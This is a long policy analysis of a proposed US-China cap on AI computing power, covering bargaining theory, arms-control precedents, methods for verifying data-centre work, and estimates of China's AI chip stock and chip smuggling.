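In Fearon's model, peace cannot be sustained when the advantage of striking first exceeds the combined damage war would do to both sides. Suppose A has a 70% chance of winning if it strikes first and a 40% chance if B strikes first, and war would do each side damage equal to 10% of the value of the stakes. The first-strike advantage is then worth 30% of the stakes and the combined damage is 20%, so no division of the stakes would keep both sides from attacking.

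The comparison with a compute cap is closest if a short lead in AI could bring permanent dominance. The forum essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* assumes it could, and argues that there is a significant risk of pre-emptive war before any state builds superintelligence. If a lead of a few months brought only commercial advantages, the cheated side could still punish the cheater, and the usual reasons for keeping agreements would apply.

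Powell (2006) argues that the same mechanism underlies preventive wars, pre-emptive attacks and disputes over anything that affects future bargaining power, such as Czechoslovakia in the Munich crisis of 1938. Chips also affect future bargaining power, because a country that accepts a smaller stock now will be in a weaker position when the terms come up for renewal. The Center for American Progress argues that slowing AI requires mutual self-interest but not trust. Self-interest may be enough to get a deal signed, but it has to hold afterwards, when the balance of power may have changed.

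Gan's model shows how weakness can make this worse. Each country gets 2.5 points if both pause and 1.0 if both race. A country that secretly advances and meets no effective response gets 3.2, while one that waits as its rival advances gets 0.6. If inspectors catch cheating in time, the other country can restart the race, and this threat deters cheating. But the example assumes that the two countries would share control equally after a race. If the weaker one expected only a fifth, the same formulas would reduce its payoff from racing to about 0.3, less than the 0.6 it would get by waiting, so its threat to restart the race would not be credible. In this example, the threat works only if the weaker country expects more than a third of the control. The points are invented, but the same problem would arise in reality if China thought it had little chance in a renewed race.

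International relations scholars have a related dispute about whether states care about their own gains or about how those gains compare with their rivals'. If a deal brings state A ten units of benefit and state B five, B is better off in absolute terms but might still refuse, for fear that A will use the extra five against it. Joseph Grieco and other realists think this fear often prevents cooperation. Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, attributes the fear to the constraints states face, such as how easily a rival can turn an advantage into force, rather than to a preference for being ahead. Duncan Snidal argued that relative gains can block cooperation between two rivals but matter much less when more states are involved. In Grieco, Powell and Snidal (1993), Grieco replied that Snidal had used assumptions that let him avoid the realist argument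 instead of answering it, and that Powell had left out other reasons to worry about relative gains.

AI looks like a difficult case on all three accounts because two countries dominate the field and the technology has military uses. But Powell's argument can also support a cap. If the cap kept both countries from building superintelligence, the leader would have less chance to turn its advantage into dominance, and China might accept a gap that it would not accept in a race.

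### What weaker powers have done before

The Baruch Plan of 1946 is the nearest precedent for a halt that the leader proposes. The United States had the only atomic bombs, and its delegate, Bernard Baruch, proposed that an international authority control all dangerous nuclear activity. No country could veto punishments, and the United States would give up its bombs last, once the controls were working. Moscow wanted existing bombs destroyed first and insisted on keeping its veto. The plan failed, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. Under the plan, the United States would still have known how to make bombs after giving them up, while the Soviet Union would have had to stop before it learned how. But Stalin's government also disliked foreign inspections, so it might well have refused even a fairer plan.

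Japan did accept an openly inferior position. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 set the battleship tonnage of Britain, the United States and Japan in the ratio 5:5:3. Japan had asked for 70% of the American total and settled for 60%. In return, Britain and the United States promised not to build new fortifications across much of the western Pacific. Japan's chief delegate, Admiral Katō Tomosaburō, also believed that Japan could not win a building race against American industry. The precedent suggests that a weaker power may accept a fixed ratio if racing would be worse and the compensation is concrete. However, many Japanese officers resented the ratio. In 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave the treaty, and the limits lapsed at the end of 1936. They had lasted less than 15 years, while the MIRI halt might need to last for decades.

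In 1963 China refused to join a treaty in which the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to ban all nuclear tests except those underground. China was about a year away from its own first test, which it carried out in October 1964. It called the treaty a fraud that would protect the three powers' monopoly, and demanded the destruction of all nuclear weapons instead. China also criticised the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as discriminatory and stayed out until 1992. By then it could join as one of five recognised nuclear powers, which let it keep its weapons while the treaty barred others from acquiring them. It had other motives too, including a wish to end its isolation after the 1989 crackdown in Beijing. But its arsenal was still far smaller than the American one, so it evidently did not require parity before accepting the treaty.

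Whether China would accept a compute cap depends a lot on which of these two decisions Beijing thinks it is repeating. China already has models close to the frontier, as it had nuclear weapons in 1992. A halt now would leave it in a small group of advanced AI powers and make it harder for others to join. But if superintelligence is what matters, China does not have it yet, and its position looks more like it did in 1963. The United States doesn't have superintelligence either, though, whereas the treaty's sponsors already had the bomb in 1963.

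China's refusal to join three-way nuclear talks is the most awkward precedent for a freeze on chips. From 2019 the United States pressed China to join its negotiations with Russia. In July 2020 Fu Cong, then head of arms control at China's foreign ministry, said China would gladly take part if the United States came down to China's level, but that he knew this would not happen. The American stockpile held about 3,800 warheads, while estimates for China ranged from just over 200 to about 320, a ratio of at least about 12 to 1 and close to the 10 to 1 in the example. In August 2025 China again called the idea of joining such talks unreasonable and unrealistic. These refusals don't show how China would respond to an equal ceiling for both countries, because nobody had offered it one.

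The American record gives China another reason for caution. Washington left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, the Iran nuclear deal in 2018, the treaty on intermediate-range missiles in 2019 and the Open Skies Treaty in 2020. It has left the Paris climate agreement twice. Leaving the missile treaty was easier to justify than some of the others, because Washington accused Russia of violating it and NATO agreed. The Iran deal is probably the most relevant to Beijing, because international inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping its main commitments. Even inspections that reveal cheating can't protect a country from a partner that leaves openly. Russia's record is no better. It suspended New START, the last treaty limiting the two largest nuclear arsenals, three years before the treaty expired in 2026.

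### Why a freeze could favour China

Refusing a cap would not by itself give China equality, because the alternative is a race in which the United States is adding chips much faster. If A adds 10 million H100-equivalents a year and B adds half a million, the ratio between them rises from 10:1 to 15:1 in two years. B would be better off with a freeze at 10:1.

A central argument of *AI 2040: Plan A*, by the nonprofit AI Futures Project, is that a cap would bring China level with the United States. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the plan would delay superintelligence until 2040, and its six authors include the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. In the plan, the United States and China first raise a shared ceiling on AI capabilities together, then pause in the mid-2030s at about the level of the best human experts. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), whose author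 contributed some of the plan's text, argues that China is losing the race, so "an enforced tie would be in their favor".

A low ceiling also makes much of the leader's advantage useless for training. A training run at the MIRI limit of 10^24 FLOP would take about four minutes on all of A's chips and about 40 minutes on all of B's, and neither country would gain much from the difference. A could still use its extra nine million chips to run existing models, but it could not lawfully use them to produce a better model by training at a larger scale. Scher and colleagues' concession that their plan "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI" is therefore quite plausible, at least for the lead in developing new models, but less convincing for the lead in using them.

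An equal ceiling might also be the only limit that both countries could justify to their own people. The forum writer alesziegler thinks China is as unlikely as the United States to accept a subordinate position in AI, and expects either a continuing race or an equal ceiling. This is a tentative judgement in a short post, but it fits China's reply on nuclear talks, in which China objected more to unequal numbers than to limits.

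A race may not offer China a way into first place either. In Gan's model, the follower gets 81% of its early progress from copying the leader. Copying can't take it past the leader, and if the leader halts, the follower needs a year to close a six-month gap. If the model is roughly right, China would give up less by accepting a cap than its recent rate of progress suggests. But Chinese leaders might expect better domestic chips or a new method to let them overtake, and a freeze would take away that chance.

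### Could better terms solve the problem?

Parity quotas would give both countries the same total computing power. A could reach parity without destroying any chips. If its stock stayed at 10 million while B's doubled every year, B would catch up in a little over three years. A could also let its total shrink by not replacing chips as they wore out. But parity would make it harder to deter the follower from cheating. Gan calculates that a follower with as much compute as the leader could make up a six-month lag in 4.4 months instead of 12, and that deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. In his example, a deal holds only if catching up takes at least 6.9 months, so it would fail under parity. If monitoring cost half as much, the minimum would fall to about 3.4 months and the deal would hold. Inspection technology may therefore have to improve before quotas can be equal.

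Review dates would reassure China that a bad ratio need not be permanent. They also suit the leader, because in Gan's model the time needed to catch up falls from 12 months to 5.7 over two years as both countries' computing power grows. With his other assumptions, the deal stops being worth its monitoring cost after about 19 months, so a review should come before then. A freeze on stocks would avoid this deadline, because growth in computing power creates it, but the freeze is also the design that preserves A's 10 to 1 advantage.

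The parties would also have to agree on what happens if a review ends in deadlock. If the limits then expired, A could wait and restart with more chips. If they continued, B could remain behind indefinitely. The forum post *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* criticises Plan A for lacking such decision procedures. Scher and colleagues suggest several conditions for ending their halt, including years of success in aligning AI with human goals and a globally monitored project to develop it further. A binding promise of a place in that project might matter more to China than its rank at the start of the halt, because the project could eventually build superintelligence.

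According to Astral Codex Ten, Plan A would give everyone in the world access to the AI systems built beneath the moving ceiling and give other countries a share of the wealth. This could greatly increase China's absolute gains, but it would do less about relative gains if American companies kept control of the systems and could cut off access. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman argues that Chinese leaders might prefer weaker AI of their own to stronger AI from an international consortium that exposed sensitive research and constrained the military. Sharing models that China could run on its own monitored chips would partly meet that objection.

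In the interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo proposes a more drastic remedy for the head start. If the deal breaks down, he would destroy the chips built since it began. Each country could hold switches that disable the other's new chips, or both could put new data centres in third countries, where a rival could destroy them with less risk of a world war. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* explains that chips pile up during a pause, so if they were left intact, a collapse could set off a faster race than the one the deal had prevented. Suppose A had grown from 10 million chips to 100 million and B from 1 million to 10 million. Destroying the new chips would return them to 10 million and 1 million, so China would avoid a larger head start but still face the original one. Friedman also warns that data centres this exposed to attack could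 tempt each side to strike first in a false alarm, which would bring back the gunslingers' problem.

Relief from export controls would directly address the most frequent request from Chinese contacts in Shanghai, and it would help B's stock to grow. Some supporters of the controls reply that Washington would give away its main leverage, since a China with plenty of chips would have less reason to sign. Both sides would take a risk, because the United States could not take back delivered chips and a new president could revoke the remaining licences. They could limit their losses by working in stages, with the United States issuing a batch of licences after each verified step. Friedman doubts that a grand bargain is realistic but still considers conditional relief worth trying.

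Friedman's main objection applies to all these remedies. Plan A would give China access to algorithms and time to catch up, and he thinks these concessions would make the deal unacceptable in Washington. But a deal that preserved a decisive American advantage would look to Beijing like containment. He notes that Plan A gives itself only a 3% to 15% chance of happening, and estimates a 48% chance that the agreement would collapse or be seriously weakened within ten years. However, this dilemma is hard to escape only while both governments care more about their rank than about losing control of AI. If they feared superintelligence enough, Washington might accept a smaller lead and Beijing might accept staying somewhat behind.

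## What inspections would a deal need, and would both sides accept them?

With today's tools, inspectors could confirm that the chips in a known data centre are switched off, but they could not reliably confirm that running chips do only what an agreement permits. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) concludes that rules on data-centre computing are not verifiable now but could be after five years of serious effort. Both governments have admitted foreign inspectors before, but AI data centres are a harder case because they hold models and methods that a rival could copy.

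### What inspectors would have to establish

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the problem into four questions: whether the declared work happened as described, whether it was allowed, whether the known data centres did anything else, and whether there are hidden ones. A country that wanted to cheat would exploit whichever question inspectors were least able to answer, so a strong check on one does little to make up for a weak check on another.

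After locating chips, inspectors under the MIRI agreement would also have to tell training from inference, measure the size of training runs, and detect forbidden research. Training and inference are harder to tell apart than they used to be, because developers now improve models by having them generate many answers and training them on the best ones.

Inspectors would need to measure the size of runs very precisely. A site with 100,000 H100s provides 3 million chip-days a month, and a forbidden run of 10^24 FLOP needs about 29,000 chip-days, so a host could hide one in about 1% of the site's monthly work. Baker and colleagues designed their methods for activities that occupy thousands of chips for several months, so some of those methods may be too coarse for a ceiling this low.

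### Watching the building

Inspectors in a data hall can count chips, read serial numbers, install cameras and check that machines are off, but they cannot tell by looking whether a chip is training a model or answering questions. The host reveals its layout and equipment but no code. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates inspections as deployable now, but says they take a lot of labour and cannot monitor a site continuously. Resident inspectors would partly solve this. Scher and colleagues note that American regulators already station two at every commercial nuclear power plant.

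Hosts can also fake what inspectors see. In 2026, American prosecutors charged three men connected with the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The prosecutors allege that the men showed inspectors replica servers with real-looking labels and serial numbers, and that one of them posed as an assistant from a local law firm. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) recommends that inspectors test whether the equipment works.

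Power meters show how hard chips are working while revealing little else. But in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) doubt that the readings could identify the type of work if a state tried to disguise it.

They think limits on the connections between chips are more promising. When a model trains across many groups of chips, the groups must constantly exchange updates. For a model with 100 billion weights, one update is about 200 gigabytes in 16-bit format. Sending it over a link limited to 100 megabytes per second would take 33 minutes, and training needs many thousands of updates. A written answer is only a few kilobytes, so inference would hardly slow down. MIRI's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* reports tests in which such limits distinguished training from inference. Inspectors would see only how much data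 moved and how fast.

Scher and Thiergart give the example of groups of 128 chips, with fast links inside each group and slow links to the outside. That would prevent a giant training run across a whole data centre. But one group of 128 H100s could reach the MIRI ceiling in about seven months. A group of 16 would need five years, though some large models would run less efficiently on groups that small. Developers are also finding ways to train with less communication between chips, which is one reason the MIRI agreement would restrict research into decentralised training.

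### Checking the work itself

Under a more precise method, the host must keep a complete record of its computing, and inspectors have random parts of it repeated. The inspectors hold a hash of each entry, a short code calculated from the data. The hash does not reveal the data, but it would no longer match if the host altered the entry. When the inspectors choose an entry, the host supplies the original and a separate computer repeats the work.

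Inspectors can detect a fairly small share of false entries by checking a random sample. If 1% of the entries are false, 300 samples have a 95% chance of including at least one. If 0.1% are false, it takes about 3,200 samples to reach 96%, according to *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026). These figures assume that inspectors recognise a false entry when they rerun its calculation. They may not, because identical AI calculations can give slightly different results, so some false entries could pass as normal variation.

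The host could also leave work out of the record. To prevent this, Cankaya and colleagues would put devices called network taps on every cable between the data centre and the outside world. The taps would calculate the hashes automatically and remove signals hidden in the timing or labelling of the data. The inspectors would receive only hashes, and the host could monitor the connection to them to make sure nothing else left. The team expects that a few engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months. The design would stop the results of secret work from leaving over the network, but it wouldn't directly prevent the work itself. It also assumes that guards would stop anyone from carrying a model out on a portable drive.

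Repeating the work exposes the host's most valuable secrets, including model weights, code and users' data. Harack and colleagues propose that the parties jointly build a neutral data centre, where neither could see the other's data and only the result of the check would leave. Scher and Thiergart call computing infrastructure that both sides trust "a tall order". *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* tries to avoid the need for chips that both sides trust by separating the powerful machines that repeat the work from much simpler devices that compare the results and control what information leaves.

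Engineers have begun to build small versions. MIRI notes that the developer Ulyssean prototyped network taps in 2025. According to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, Ulyssean is testing network taps and repeated computation on a rack of Nvidia H200s. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes a first installation of two servers with eight H100s each. An independent team will try to defeat the checks, and the results will be public even if they are negative. Both companies have an interest in presenting verification as achievable, so the independent attacks will be more informative than the companies' own descriptions. The tests are also tiny. Lucid's uses 16 chips, the most that the MIRI agreement would let anyone keep without monitoring.

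### Chips that report on themselves

AI chips could in principle sign a log of everything they do, which would give inspectors the fullest view. Some chips already support confidential computing, which lets two parties run an agreed program on private data without either seeing the other's data. Baker and colleagues describe a pilot in which the UK AI Security Institute used it with Anthropic to run confidential safety tests, but they expect that skilled attackers could break current versions.

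Scher and colleagues think it would take two to five years to develop reporting features that resist a capable state. Adding them to existing chips might then take another year or two. The deeper problem, according to Harack and colleagues, is that nobody can examine the whole structure of a leading chip without destroying it. Devices outside the chip can use older, simpler technology, which the two sides could inspect or manufacture together.

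### What people and spies can find

Forbidden research may need only a few people and ordinary computers, so it is the hardest activity to detect through hardware. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 possible ways to check for such research, including search warrants and reviews of training code, and warns that some are not ready and others may prove undesirable.

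The MIRI agreement relies partly on there being few leading researchers, and Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff. American and Chinese officials would interview people who had worked on restricted topics, and the home government could watch for misconduct. They would also place auditors in high-risk organisations. Whistleblowers and their families could get asylum abroad. These methods need little new technology, but Baker and colleagues think their effectiveness is unclear because it depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. Chinese engineers might also say little in interviews if a Chinese official is present.

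Intelligence agencies would look for violations with or without an agreement. The MIRI draft would give the host country 24 hours to admit inspectors after the council approved a surprise visit. Inspectors might still find a hidden building after that delay, but the host could delete a model in minutes. Computing leaves no residue comparable to the traces of uranium that nuclear inspectors can find long after the material has gone, so inspectors would need records that began before anyone became suspicious.

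| Method | What inspectors learn | What the host exposes | Readiness in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-site inspectors and cameras | What equipment is there and whether it is on | Layout and equipment | Usable now |
| Power monitoring | How hard the chips are working | Activity levels | Meters exist, but cannot reliably identify the work |
| Bandwidth limits | How much data moves and how fast | Traffic volumes and some network design | Promising tests; needs modest changes to equipment |
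| Network taps | Hashes of the traffic | Little, if the taps are secure | Small prototypes |
| Re-running samples | Whether the work matches the record | Weights, code and data, if security fails | Small pilots; probably years from full scale |
| On-chip reporting | Potentially everything the chip does | Potentially the same | Two to five years, then installation |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | What staff are willing to say | Staff knowledge | Usable now, with uncertain results |
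| National intelligence | Whatever agencies find | Not under the host's control | In use now, but hard to share as proof |

If an agreement took effect before the technical methods for verification were ready, the MIRI draft would require operators to switch off any chips that inspectors could not check well enough. Inspectors could verify that the chips were off, but the shutdown would be expensive. It would also make the plan less appealing to members, since a main benefit for them is that they can keep running existing models.

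Waiting could also make a deal harder to verify. Scher and colleagues argue that it is much easier to check that nobody is training a new model than to check that an existing one is not doing forbidden research. In August 2025 they thought that existing models were not obviously capable enough for this to matter. A year later, China's safety framework described a trend towards AI systems that help to build better ones.

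### Why Beijing distrusts reporting chips

In May 2025 members of the US Congress introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require exported AI chips to have a way of verifying their location. In July the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks (hidden ways to access or control a device) in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market. The regulator cited calls by American lawmakers for tracking features in exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors.

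Avellar and Grunewald suggest using export enforcement to test tools for a later international agreement. This makes technical sense, but it could make the tools harder for Beijing to accept, because Chinese officials would first encounter them as a way to enforce American chip restrictions. The MIRI draft adds to this problem by allowing for chips that its council could disable remotely. China would have a veto in the council, but it would still worry that American intelligence could find a way to disable the chips without permission. Washington would have similar doubts about reports from Huawei's chips. External devices therefore look more acceptable to both sides.

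Despite its reputation for secrecy, China has admitted international inspectors to its chemical plants hundreds of times under the Chemical Weapons Convention. In 2002 it became the first of the five recognised nuclear powers to bring an additional protocol with the IAEA into force, although its version mainly covers nuclear dealings with other countries. These inspections mostly involve declared sites and follow agreed procedures. The chemical treaty also allows surprise "challenge" inspections, but no state requested one in the treaty's first 28 years. The MIRI draft models its own challenge inspections on these.

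China has been more wary of inspections based on foreign intelligence. In 1993 the United States accused a Chinese ship, the Yinhe, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. China eventually allowed a search in Saudi Arabia. The search found no such ingredients, but the United States refused to apologise. Three years later, during talks on a nuclear test ban, China resisted letting national intelligence trigger inspections. It accepted a compromise under which 30 of the 51 members of an executive council must approve each inspection.

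A dispute over company accounts may be the closest precedent for AI inspections. For over a decade, China refused to let American regulators fully inspect the audit records of Chinese companies listed in New York, partly on grounds of state secrecy. After Congress threatened to remove the companies from American stock exchanges, the two sides agreed on access in 2022, and the inspections took place in Hong Kong. This suggests that Beijing can compromise on sensitive records when refusal has serious consequences and the location is acceptable. But a model's weights, unlike audit records, could help an American company build a competing product.

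### Would Washington open its own data centres?

Vice President JD Vance, whom Cankaya and colleagues quote, said in 2025 that he did not know whether the United States should pause dangerous AI development, because China might not pause too. Good inspections in China would address that concern, but the MIRI agreement would also bring Chinese inspectors to America, and Congress has disliked such reciprocity before. Its 1998 law implementing the Chemical Weapons Convention let the president refuse any inspection that might threaten national security and barred inspectors from taking samples out of the country for analysis.

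In 1999 the US Senate rejected the nuclear test ban treaty, partly because opponents doubted that monitors could detect small explosions. A treaty on computing power would need the same two-thirds majority. The president could try to make an executive agreement instead, but would probably still need Congress to fund the inspections and give officials new powers over private data centres.

AI companies might be more willing than Congress to accept inspections. Amodo reports that in July 2026 leading figures from all the major developers asked the government to support tools for controlling the pace of AI development. In *AI Verification*, Harack (2026) argues that new tools could let states and firms prove compliance without exposing their secrets. A company would still want strong evidence that these tools were secure before trusting them with its model weights, since a single leak could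 give a rival the product of years of work. American labs currently have more to lose from a leak than Chinese labs because their models are ahead.

Military computing would be the hardest to inspect. The MIRI agreement would rely more on automated checks and allow less physical access at sensitive sites. Scher and colleagues concede that other members might see this as unfair. The reduced access would also give a government an obvious place to cheat.

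### One visit to each side

Suppose Chinese inspectors visit an American lab's site in Texas with 100,000 H100s, while American inspectors visit a Chinese cloud company's site in Inner Mongolia with the equivalent of 10,000. Both hosts have declared that they only ran existing models in the past month.

The Americans first ask for the chips' serial numbers. Some of the chips are smuggled Nvidia products, and American prosecutors could use the numbers to trace the sellers. The Chinese host offers a simple count instead, but the Super Micro case is a reason not to accept one. Giving the numbers only to the agreement's technical body would not keep them from Washington, because the MIRI draft requires that body to pass everything it receives to both governments. China would probably want Washington to promise not to use the numbers to enforce its export controls.

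Chinese inspectors at a data center in Texas might ask how the chips are connected, to confirm that the network is too slow for training. The American lab might regard the design as a trade secret. The lab could cover most of the equipment and let the inspectors measure a random selection of links, much as chemical plants may cover sensitive equipment during inspections.

Next, both teams compare the declared work with the total capacity. A forbidden run would use 10% of the Chinese site's monthly capacity but only 1% of the American site's. The American records would have to be ten times as precise to give the same assurance, so an equal ceiling would require the side with more chips to reveal more. American officials might see this as a second concession on top of the ceiling.

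Each site also has a locked hall where the armed forces rent 1,000 H100-equivalents, enough to complete a forbidden run in a month. Each team wants to enter the other's hall and keep its own closed. They could agree to measure the power and data going in and out, as American and Soviet inspectors once checked vehicles leaving missile factories without entering the factories. But the meters would not show what the chips were doing, and the run could take place entirely within the hall. The remaining options are to let inspectors in at least once to slow the links between the chips, or to limit each closed hall to 16 H100-equivalents. That limit would keep foreigners out, but both militaries would have to move most of their AI work into halls that the other side inspects.

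## Could anyone count China's AI chips?

Foreign inspectors could probably find most of China's AI chips, but on present evidence they could not prove that a Chinese declaration was complete. The low and high ends of the best public estimate of what China can use differ by three million H100-equivalents, and just 3,000 hidden H100-equivalents could reach the MIRI ceiling in about ten days.

### What a first declaration must contain

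Any limit on chips starts from a baseline inventory, the first agreed count of what each party holds. Without it, inspectors who found 5,000 chips in a warehouse could not tell whether anyone had broken the rules.

Article V of the agreement by Scher and colleagues gives each member 120 days to find every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, move it to a declared site and submit a register. The register lists the location, type and number of the chips, their serial numbers where available, and the connections between them. Members must update it every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Broken chips count as working until inspectors certify that they have been destroyed.

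The limit covers memory as well as speed, so a cluster also exceeds it if its chips have more combined memory than 16 H100s, which is 1,280 gigabytes. This matters in China because its most common legally imported AI chip, Nvidia's H20, has only about 15% of an H100's speed but 96 gigabytes of memory. An owner could keep 106 H20s outside the register if only speed counted, but the memory limit reduces that to 13, so two ordinary eight-chip servers would be too many.

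Each member registers the chips on its own territory. Chips that a Chinese company rents in Malaysia would therefore belong in Malaysia's register, and if Malaysia stayed out of the agreement, they might not be registered at all.

Scher and colleagues think sites with 100,000 chips are easy to find and sites with 10,000 are probably fairly easy. They are unsure about sites with 1,000, and expect that finding clusters of fewer than 100 may be quite difficult. They also consider having members declare the largest sites within 10 days and those with more than 10,000 chips within another 30 days. This would give inspectors the time they need to build up capacity, but it would also give a cheating government longer to hide its smaller clusters.

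### China's stock, source by source

The most complete public breakdown is ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from April 2026. It adds up chips from every known source to get 2.8 million H100-equivalents, about 1.8 million of them in China itself.

| Source | Central estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% range | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports since 2020 | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 | Sellers' filings and sales estimates |
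| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million | Company reports and rated speeds |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million | Simulation from known cases |
| Rented abroad | 1.03 million | 600,000 to 1.8 million | Simulation from known overseas sites |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million | Sum of the above |

The legal imports came in three waves. Before the first US controls of October 2022, Chinese buyers acquired about 198,000 Nvidia A100s. Over the next year they bought about 237,000 A800s and H800s, which Nvidia had designed to stay just within the rules. After Washington tightened the rules again, Nvidia sold them roughly 1.5 million H20s up to April 2025. H20s make up three-quarters of the legal chips but under half of their computing power, so a declaration of chip numbers alone would be nearly meaningless.

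ChinaTalk left out sales of the more powerful H200, which Washington had agreed to license, because nobody had confirmed the orders. Large deliveries would have made the total out of date. But Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* reported in November 2026 that Nvidia had lost access to the Chinese market, so licensed sales may have added little.

Huawei accounts for more than three-quarters of the Chinese-made computing power, with about 1.25 million Ascend chips. Nine smaller firms supply most of the rest. The number of chips is fairly well documented, and more figures may become public as some of these firms list on stock exchanges. The chips' actual speed is less certain, and it affects whether a given cluster falls above or below a limit.

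Rented computing power is the largest and least certain item. ChinaTalk started from known projects, such as a cluster in the Malaysian state of Johor for ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and added an allowance for undiscovered ones. By this estimate, rented chips make up over a third of the total. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank that Singh cites, forecasts a lower share, a quarter of China's AI compute by the end of 2026 and a third a year later. It made that forecast before the US rule on remote access, which was due to start on 19 November, could have had any effect.

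Carnegie Endowment (2026) concludes that Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on rented Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. An inventory of only the chips inside China could therefore miss the ones used to train some of China's best models. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies can use chips abroad for large training runs, because of the delay in sending signals between countries. That delay would matter if one run were split between China and Malaysia, but a company can do the whole run in Malaysia and send the finished model home.

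There are two rough checks on the total. A companion ChinaTalk article worked backwards from the computing that Chinese AI companies need to train and run their models, and also reached about 2.8 million. Its author says this method is less precise than counting chips and involved a lot of guessing. A reader's comment under the first article cites a Chinese government speech that puts the country's AI computing power at 1.59 million petaFLOP per second at the end of 2025. If that refers to 16-bit arithmetic, it equals about 1.6 million H100-equivalents, close to ChinaTalk's estimate of 1.8 million inside China. The speech may be the closest so far to an official declaration, but a single national total doesn't identify any sites for inspectors to visit.

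### How many chips have smugglers brought in?

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives the most detailed estimate of smuggling, with a central figure of 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025 and a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch AI used two methods. The first starts with the roughly 282,000 H100-equivalents that indictments and press investigations allege were diverted or went missing. Epoch AI reduces that number to account for false allegations, then scales it up to account for undetected cases, which gives about 530,000. The second method multiplies the number of grey-market dealers in China by how much each one sells, which gives about 700,000.

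Most of the uncertainty comes from not knowing what share of smuggling investigators detect. If they detected 80% of it, the alleged 282,000 would imply a true total of about 350,000, but if they detected only 10%, the total would be 2.8 million. Epoch AI assumes about 25%, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, and says the evidence is inconclusive.

Other estimates are similar, but they are not independent. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), gives a widely used estimate of 140,000 smuggled chips for 2024, with a range of about 20,000 to 800,000. ChinaTalk based its figure on this estimate, and Epoch AI took much of its model of the grey market from the same paper. If CNAS misjudged the number of dealers, all three estimates would be wrong in the same direction.

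Trade statistics also suggest smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. Countries' trade figures often disagree for innocent reasons, such as goods in transit, but rarely by a factor of six.

The court cases establish much less than the estimates suggest. The largest is the Super Micro indictment, which alleges that the defendants diverted $2.5 billion worth of servers. Prosecutors claim that $510 million worth reached China in April and May 2025. No court has tested either number yet. One of the better-established cases is far smaller. A plea deal involving the company Hao Global covers 1,776 H100s believed to have reached China. Even those could finish a run of 10^24 FLOP in about 16 days.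 By November 2026, US prosecutors had charged 17 people in six smuggling investigations under the Trump administration, according to dpa-AFX's *US Govt. Confirms Investigating Megaspeed Over Chip Exports*.

### The Megaspeed affair

Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, shows how hard it is to account for chips even with the maker's records. Press investigations quoted by Epoch AI found that it had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, for $4.6 billion, by November 2025. Nvidia had catalogued the equivalent of about 86,000 at the company's sites. That leaves about 50,000 chips unaccounted for, or about 111,000 H100-equivalents because most were newer models. They are suspected to have gone to China, but no authority has publicly established where they are. Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none went there.

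The official findings are narrow. Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs reports in *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026) that companies under investigation bought servers and exported them through Singapore to Malaysia. Police have been examining whether the servers then went elsewhere, contrary to the declarations. They found insufficient evidence that Alice Huang, Megaspeed's former head, had committed an offence over those declarations, but concluded that she had knowingly understated her role in the company. They warned her and barred her from returning. The investigation of Megaspeed and six other people continues. The US Commerce and Justice Departments have confirmed an investigation that began in 2024, but their statement refers only to criminal conduct that "may have occurred".

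Other claims remain allegations. The New York Times reported that a Malaysian subsidiary of Megaspeed kept receiving large shipments for eight months after Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June 2025. Nvidia replied that the Commerce Department had allowed the shipments, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company*. Megaspeed says the reports about its business are unsupported by evidence, according to Financial Express' *Megaspeed breaks silence on Alice Huang*. US officials also reportedly suspect Alice Huang of spying for China, which Beijing denies, but settling that question would not show where the chips are.

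The investigators had advantages that treaty inspectors might lack. Nvidia is an American company, Singapore was conducting its own investigation, and American officials visited Megaspeed in June 2025. Even so, Singapore's police say they received little help in getting information from Super Micro, which had supplied servers relevant to the case. If two friendly governments can't trace 50,000 chips in over a year, 120 days looks short for counting a whole country's chips.

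### Why the number missing matters more than the percentage

If China declared its chips but missed 1% of 3 million H100-equivalents, the 30,000 left out could do about 10^24 FLOP a day at 40% utilisation. They would reach the MIRI ceiling in 23 hours and could complete a training run a hundred times larger than that in about three months.

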